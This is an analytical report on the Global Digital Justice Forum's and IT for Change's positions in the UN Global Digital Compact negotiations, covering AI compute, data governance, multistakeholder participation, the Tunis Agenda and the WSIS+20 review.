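IT for Change's main objection to the AI plan was about computing power. The Forum's March submission had called for AI that served "human-centric innovation, epistemic justice and regenerative development". Epistemic justice means, roughly, that different peoples' knowledge counts, which is hard to achieve if the same few companies make every model. IT for Change accepted that adapting the dominant American models might be practical in the short run, but wanted developing countries to build the capacity to make their own.

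The Forum complained that the Zero Draft offered developing countries only the use of existing AI models. This was true of the Fund, the only part of the AI plan with a sum of money attached, which would develop computing capacity "that can apply existing AI models to localized data sets" (paragraph 50(b)). But the complaint was too broad as a description of the whole draft. In paragraph 49(d), governments also committed to partnerships that would "facilitate AI model training and development" and to cooperation between developing countries on computing, data and talent.

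Rev 1 removed the restriction, so that the Fund would support "the development of compute capacity". Rev 2 added access to open models, training data and computing power, and Rev 3 kept them. IT for Change still made the same complaint about Rev 4, reading one paragraph as limiting poorer countries to importing and customising foreign models. Yet its article on the adopted text, also on Bot Populi, lists "open training data and compute" among the infrastructure that the Compact recognises. By then the wording on computing had improved but the Fund had disappeared, so money was the bigger problem.

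IT for Change wanted to go further than any of the drafts. It argued that the dominance of large companies steers research towards methods that need enormous amounts of data and computing, at the expense of smaller models and other approaches. It proposed an international research institution to develop publicly funded models. The institution would have its own computing infrastructure and be organised like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where governments share the cost of machines that few could afford alone.

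The comparison works well for sharing costs but less well for competition, since particle physics laboratories have no commercial competitors, while a public AI laboratory would have to keep up with firms that release new models every few months. IT for Change did not estimate the cost, name the governments that would pay or explain how researchers in poorer countries would get computing time. No draft up to Rev 3 included the idea.

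### The link between data and AI

In its May statement, the Forum warned that negotiating data flows separately from AI would undermine the result for developing countries. It gave no example, but data is one of the few things that a country without large AI companies can bargain with. If such a country agrees to free data flows in one negotiation, it has less to offer when it asks for models or computing power in another.

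The Zero Draft had linked AI to cross-border data flows in a way the Forum was unlikely to welcome. The draft's partnerships on AI capacity would also promote "incentives for cross-border data exchange". Rev 1 removed that phrase without replacing it. It acknowledged that AI systems' use of data could increase privacy risks, but did not address the Forum's economic point.

### Workers and the environment in AI supply chains

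IT for Change's commentary on Rev 4 detailed the harm to workers and the environment that the Forum had complained of in May. Workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico label data and moderate content for the supply chains of companies such as Meta and OpenAI, and many have no guaranteed minimum wage. Data centres use water and produce emissions, and chip factories produce hazardous waste. Oil companies use AI to find more oil. After a Greenpeace exposé in 2020, some technology firms promised to stop making tools for that purpose, but IT for Change had little faith in such promises.

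Rev 1 mentioned the possible negative effects of new technologies on "labour and employment", and Rev 2 added the environment. The labour wording fits jobs lost to automation better than the conditions of people who help build AI. The human rights section has a similar gap, because it would have governments uphold human rights throughout a technology's life cycle to keep "users" safe, a term that does not cover workers such as content moderators in Nairobi.

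The Compact asks companies to carry out human rights due diligence but does not require it. Under the UN Guiding Principles, due diligence extends to harm linked to a company's business relationships, which would include a contractor that hires data labellers. After the Compact was adopted, IT for Change said that decent work also requires a right to transparent and accountable management wherever algorithms direct workers.

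### What followed the adoption

In October 2024, IT for Change advised civil society to make "data justice", rather than interoperability, the central idea of the new working group. At the group's first meeting, in May 2025, the United States argued that states should govern data nationally, in keeping with their sovereignty, and that the group should share information and build capacity instead of writing universal principles, according to Digital Watch. IT for Change also defends each country's freedom to set its own data policy, but it wants global rules on who benefits. The American position would have preserved that freedom without adding such rules. The Gambia and civil society members wanted explicit remedies for imbalances of power.

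In July 2025 the members agreed terms of reference that simply cite paragraph 48, avoiding an argument over its wording. They divided the work into four tracks: principles, interoperability, benefit-sharing and data flows. By September the secretariat had summarised the first submissions from members and observers on each track. The interoperability paper listed gains for trade, public services and innovation, but also warned of lower data protection standards and greater market concentration, much as IT for Change had. It identified ways for countries to work together without fully harmonising their laws. The benefit-sharing paper called for more research on who gains from data-driven innovation. Because the papers are summaries of submissions, they do not commit governments to anything.

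Anita Gurumurthy, IT for Change's executive director, is a member of the group. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (2026), she urged the group to treat the four subjects together.

The group's report is for the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027. The work has taken longer than planned. The sixth meeting, scheduled for April 2026, took place in June, with a first draft of the report up for discussion. The group met again in September, and UNCTAD's notice for a meeting on 4 and 5 November, *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, still described the series as preparation for the report. The draft connects data governance with AI governance, a link the Forum had found missing from Rev 1. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes a passage from the draft on the "need for coordinated governance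 approaches across both spheres".

The General Assembly agreed the terms of the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025, and both now exist. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (October 2026) considers what the first dialogue means for human rights. Governments remain divided over the UN's role in AI governance. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and followed objections from the United States and the European Union.

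The Fund has made the least visible progress. In October 2024, IT for Change still called it "proposed" and suggested the Digital Development Tax as one way to finance it. Two years later, the site menu on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* page listed the panel and the dialogue under AI governance, but no fund.

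## Participation, transparency and the role of governments

The Forum thought governments consulted the people affected too little during the negotiations. It also feared that the largest companies would have too much influence over later decisions, which were to be made through open-ended talks between governments, companies and civil society. Many groups shared the complaint about consultation, but some of them worried more about governments than about companies.

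### Consultation during the negotiations

In its March 2024 comments, the Forum asked for access to information and prior consultation of affected communities. IT for Change's *Written Input to the Structural Elements of the Global Digital Compact* (2024) described democratic participation as a way to keep international cooperation from deepening inequalities between countries and peoples. In August the Forum still wanted "much deeper consultation", and IT for Change made a similar point on Bot Populi after the Compact was adopted.

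The Forum spoke at the co-facilitators' online consultations in February, May and August and also sent written comments. However, only governments could take part in the negotiations.

### The unpublished third revision

The co-facilitators sent Rev 3 to governments under the silence procedure on Friday 12 July 2024. According to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), governments had 72 hours to object. The UN had published the earlier drafts but withheld this one.

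Some outsiders had the draft anyway. ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 15 July, quotes most of the section on internet governance and calls it an improvement on earlier versions. ICANN also held a webinar on the draft before the deadline, partly so that participants could contact their governments.

More than ten states objected, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a report from DENIC, the registry for German domain names. It listed the United States, Russia, the EU and the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, among the objectors. On 17 July Veni Markovski of ICANN told a mailing list that governments had reopened passages on internet governance, including the paragraph on who takes part in it, the pledge to support the UN's Internet Governance Forum and the pledge on internet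 shutdowns. He did not yet know what the objections were, and only member states would take part in the talks that followed.

The DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the internet* (2024) described the wider community as "entirely blind" about the disagreements. That is a little too strong, since anyone who had read Markovski's message knew where some of them lay. On the same list, Mallory Knodel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, replied that advocates who didn't know the objections could still send governments suggested edits to every reopened paragraph. This only helped groups that had the text and knew which paragraphs to edit. The UN had published Rev 3 by about 11 August, according to *On why the UN Global Digital Compact is a Trojan horse* (2024), by a blogger who gives only the first name Jean.

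On 19 July, in a joint brief that ECNL published, 35 organisations and two individuals asked how civil society could "endorse a text that has been negotiated only among States", as Rev 3 invited it to do. They also wanted proper consultation before governments created any new UN body.

The Forum did not sign the brief, and neither did IT for Change or any other member the Forum had named in 2023. The closest link is InternetBolivia.org, which signed the brief and had endorsed the Forum's 2023 submission. The protest about secrecy therefore came from other groups, although it fits the Forum's March demand for access to information. Many of the signatories were organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the two camps did not divide neatly into North and South.

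### The Tunis Agenda and its two mechanisms

The second complaint relates to the 2005 Tunis Agenda, which set out two mechanisms for internet policy. The first is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss policy. It has no oversight powers and makes no binding decisions.

The second is "enhanced cooperation", which was supposed to let governments carry out their roles in international internet policy on an equal footing with one another. The Agenda excluded day-to-day technical and operational matters from this. Many developing countries wanted the mechanism because the United States had far more influence over the internet than they did, through its companies and its authority over ICANN.

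Enhanced cooperation never took a settled form. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development hosted two working groups on it, and both ended without consensus. IT for Change's April commentary for the South Centre blamed the United States and its digital companies. It argued that they had treated the IGF as the place to work out enhanced cooperation, and that this violated the 2005 agreement because the IGF was only for dialogue.

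Another, less political explanation is that a working group will probably fail if it cannot agree on what it is supposed to design, even without sabotage. Kleinwächter (2024), a scholar of internet governance, pointed out that governments had never agreed on a definition. His summer school had suggested one in 2008 that covered communication, coordination and collaboration among governments and other groups. Under that definition, much of the work was already happening, whereas the Forum wanted a new intergovernmental mechanism.

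The United States gave up its formal supervision of ICANN's central functions in 2016, which removed one of the original grievances. The Global Digital Justice Forum still considered the matter unsettled because ICANN remained under US jurisdiction and governments had no shared process for internet policy. In 2023 it asked for a mechanism separate from the IGF. It warned that without one, governments acting alone, as in the US-China standoff, could split the internet into incompatible parts.

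IT for Change thought the Zero Draft widened the gap by treating data and AI as separate from internet governance. It saw data and AI as the modern form of the policy questions that governments had left open in 2005. A UN working group had listed data protection, consumer rights and intellectual property among those questions that year.

### Open dialogue and company influence

In its commentary on Rev 4, IT for Change called the Compact's approach "laissez-faire multistakeholderism", meaning the belief that a policy in the public interest will emerge if governments, companies and everyone else simply meet and talk. In its view, the draft did not specify who could speak for which group, or how to weigh a company's interests against those of the people its products affect.

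Attending meetings on AI, data and cybersecurity is expensive. A large company can send staff to every one for years, while a farmers' union or a small ministry may manage only one. If anyone with an interest can join, the best-funded participants will usually attend most often. IT for Change therefore wanted the Compact to set rules on representation and to decide for each issue which groups were relevant.

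The AI panel is an example of the second gap. Two co-facilitators would draw up its terms through negotiations between governments and "consultations with other relevant stakeholders". IT for Change asked how the consultations would affect the negotiations and found no answer in Rev 4. The July brief raised a similar concern about Rev 3, but its signatories wanted more influence for civil society and technical experts, while IT for Change mainly wanted to limit companies' influence.

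As evidence, IT for Change cited work by Mary Ann Manahan and Madhuresh Kumar, who had found more than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives on digital policy since 2000. IT for Change argued on Bot Populi that powerful countries and large technology companies had dominated these initiatives. It also compared them with COVAX, the partnership that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries. In its view, COVAX left in place the patent rules behind the vaccine shortage. The number of initiatives shows how common the model is, but it is little evidence of whose views prevailed in them. The comparison with COVAX is imperfect because COVAX was a purchasing scheme, not a policy forum.

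Whoever applies rules on representation could misuse them. A government that chose the civil society delegates could leave out its critics. Talks between governments also do not keep companies out, because companies lobby governments. In IT for Change's own account of enhanced cooperation, for example, the United States protected its technology firms' interests.

### Binding rules or more soft law

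The Forum's preferred remedy was binding law. The *Statement to the Co-Facilitators of the Global Digital Compact Process*, which IT for Change and the Forum made jointly in February 2024, called for a clear separation of the roles and powers of governments, companies and others. It warned that UN policymaking would otherwise be "held hostage to a corporate takeover".

Most multistakeholder initiatives produce soft law, principles and pledges that nobody can enforce. The Forum's 2023 submission cited the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge against terrorist content online that governments and technology companies made after a gunman attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. The Forum judged such frameworks ineffective against online hate and the algorithms that spread it.

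IT for Change was less strict in practice. In April it praised the Zero Draft for "useful proposals" on UN guidance and soft law. By Rev 4 it wanted governments to start again and work towards a binding "global digital constitutionalism", a set of basic rules, grounded in human rights, that would limit both companies and states. These positions are compatible if soft law is a first step towards binding rules, but Rev 4 didn't set out any further steps.

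The case for soft law is that governments will sign it. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and the countries with the largest technology companies have the most reason to stay out. A treaty without them could still help its members regulate foreign platforms together, but it would not bind the companies' home governments.

### The technologists' letter and the Forum's reply

Nearly 40 engineers and internet specialists, including the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, had the opposite fear. On 1 July they wrote to the UN Secretary-General and his technology envoy that some proposals for the Compact could be read as requiring "more centralized governance". *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (Appelquist, Baron, Beeman and colleagues, 2024) argued that the internet has no centre of control because it consists of separate networks that each join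 for their own reasons. Open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force develop its technical standards by consensus, and the signatories had noticed governments trying to impose a hierarchy on such technical matters.

They did not oppose all regulation. They accepted that governments had to deal with abuses and that technical design alone could not solve misinformation or inequality. Like the Forum, they complained that groups outside government had "only weak ways to participate" in the negotiations.

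The letter was weak because it named no clause. The latest draft at the time, Rev 2, reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches" to internet governance, and an engineer could have read "multilateral" as an opening for government control. But the drafts left technical standards with the bodies that already wrote them. ICANN noted that even the Zero Draft had left out a proposed Digital Cooperation Forum run by governments. Rev 3, which went to governments eleven days after the letter, removed "multilateral" from the passage.

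The Global Digital Justice Forum replied on 15 August. It acknowledged the engineers' "enormous work" and wanted them involved in the Compact, but it disagreed with them on three points:

- The existing system was not worth defending as it stood, because a few companies had taken over much of a once-open internet.
- Governments have a duty to guarantee people's right to take a full and equal part in the digital economy and society, and the Compact was a much-needed agreement to uphold it.
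- The draft was itself multistakeholder, so it did not hand the internet over to governments alone.

In Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today* (2024), Roberto Bissio of Social Watch illustrated the second point by comparing technology companies with sweet manufacturers. The United States bans chocolate eggs with toys inside because they might harm children, and trade rules allow this. But governments that try to restrain social media and AI companies, he argued, face threats of lawsuits. He wanted technology companies to have at least the same responsibilities as a sweet manufacturer.

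The same article reports that Cerf and Carol Roach, who chaired the IGF's advisory group, endorsed Rev 3 on 19 August, and it calls the endorsement backtracking. It may not have been, because Cerf had signed the July letter in a personal capacity, before Rev 3 existed. In August he wrote as chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel, about a draft that called the IGF the "primary multistakeholder platform" for discussing internet governance.

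### Was the Forum consistent?

In 2023 the Forum urged governments to reject "equal footing" multistakeholder governance outright, but a year later it defended a draft partly because the draft was multistakeholder. The two positions are consistent if "multistakeholder" covers different arrangements. The Forum did not object to consulting companies, and it wanted a strong role for civil society, but it opposed giving companies the same standing as governments when decisions are made. Rev 3 fits this view reasonably well, because under the United Nations text companies and others take part "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities". This wording comes from the WSIS agreements and does not give everyone an equal say.

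The reply was more generous to the draft than the Forum's other statements were. Rev 3 had no rules on representation, and IT for Change attacked Rev 4 for the same omission a few weeks later. In the Bot Populi article, Nandini Chami of IT for Change compared the faith in multistakeholder governance to the emperor's new clothes. The Forum seems to have kept its principle but played down its doubts, probably because it preferred an imperfect Compact to the arrangements the engineers were defending.

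The Forum also had less reason than it suggested to dismiss the engineers' fear. In its 2023 submission, it called on governments to expand the International Telecommunication Regulations, a UN treaty, to include binding standards on security, interoperability and data protection for every country, replacing some voluntary technical guidance. No draft of the Compact proposed this, but it is close to what the engineers feared.

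### The worry about state power

The July brief began with how governments use their power over the internet. It called for Rev 3 to rule out mass surveillance and protect end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. It warned that the draft would let governments centralise and nationalise internet governance. It objected even to the draft's new description of the internet as "reliable", because no earlier agreement had defined the word and a government could use it to justify intervention.

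The Forum also had a practical objection to the new UN office for digital cooperation proposed in Rev 3. It expected the office to draw discussions to New York, where civil society has limited access to UN buildings. Smaller organisations had spent twenty years learning to work through the IGF and WSIS meetings held elsewhere.

The Forum shared many of these concerns. In its 2023 submission, it called for a right to encryption and argued that laws forcing companies to scan everyone's private messages were a disproportionate intrusion. It was less clear about what would happen if the governments in charge of a new global system were the offenders. A binding treaty could restrain them, but governments would have to write it, and many want the surveillance powers it would limit.

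### What the adopted text settled

The final wording gave something to both sides. Between Rev 3 and Rev 4, governments restored the reference to enhanced cooperation, and they later added "multi-stakeholder" to the description of internet governance.

| Subject | Rev 3 | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Internet governance | "Global in nature" | "Global and multi-stakeholder in nature" |
| Enhanced cooperation | No mention | Governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, including on enhanced cooperation |
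| Money for the IGF | Voluntary | Voluntary, partly to bring in more participants from developing countries |
| Shutdowns | Governments refrain; any restrictions must meet four legal principles | Governments refrain; no wording on permitted restrictions |

The return of enhanced cooperation matched a concern about the WSIS mandate that the Forum had raised on 22 August, five days before the date on Rev 4. Developing countries had pressed for the same thing for years, so the Forum cannot claim sole credit. The gain was small because the United Nations text reaffirms the idea without defining it, setting a deadline or naming a body to carry it out, a criticism IT for Change had already made of Rev 4.

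IT for Change thought voluntary funding for the IGF was too little to bring in enough participants from poorer countries. Alexander, who otherwise agreed with little of the Forum's position, also called the lack of progress on the IGF's funding "a pity" when she read Rev 4.

The human rights groups did better on shutdowns than seemed likely from Rev 4. The adopted pledge drops the reference to national legislation but does not restore the four principles. The groups did not stop the new office, now the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Compact still has no rules on who may represent companies or civil society. In October 2024, IT for Change urged activists to seek safeguards against company influence when the data working group chose its members.

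### The 2025 review of WSIS

The twenty-year review of WSIS gave the Forum another chance to raise these points. The Compact called for the review to identify how WSIS bodies could support the Compact. IT for Change wanted the review to add a dedicated line of work on digital human rights. In 2024 it had also hoped that governments would use the run-up to the review to plan for international control of the internet's core resources.

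The Global Digital Justice Forum's *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* (2025) called the vision of a people-centred information society, set out at the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005, "still an aspiration for the majority". In its comments on the first draft of the summit's 20-year review, the Forum argued that social media had failed to give people an equal voice, that online marketplaces had mostly enriched a few companies, and that wider connectivity had not made societies more equal.

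The General Assembly adopted the review's outcome in December 2025 and made the IGF a permanent UN forum. Until then, governments had renewed its mandate for five or ten years at a time. Permanent status gave the IGF the security its supporters had wanted, among them many of the engineers and human rights groups. The change met only part of the Forum's demand, because the IGF remains a place for discussion and cannot make the binding rules the Forum had sought since 2023.
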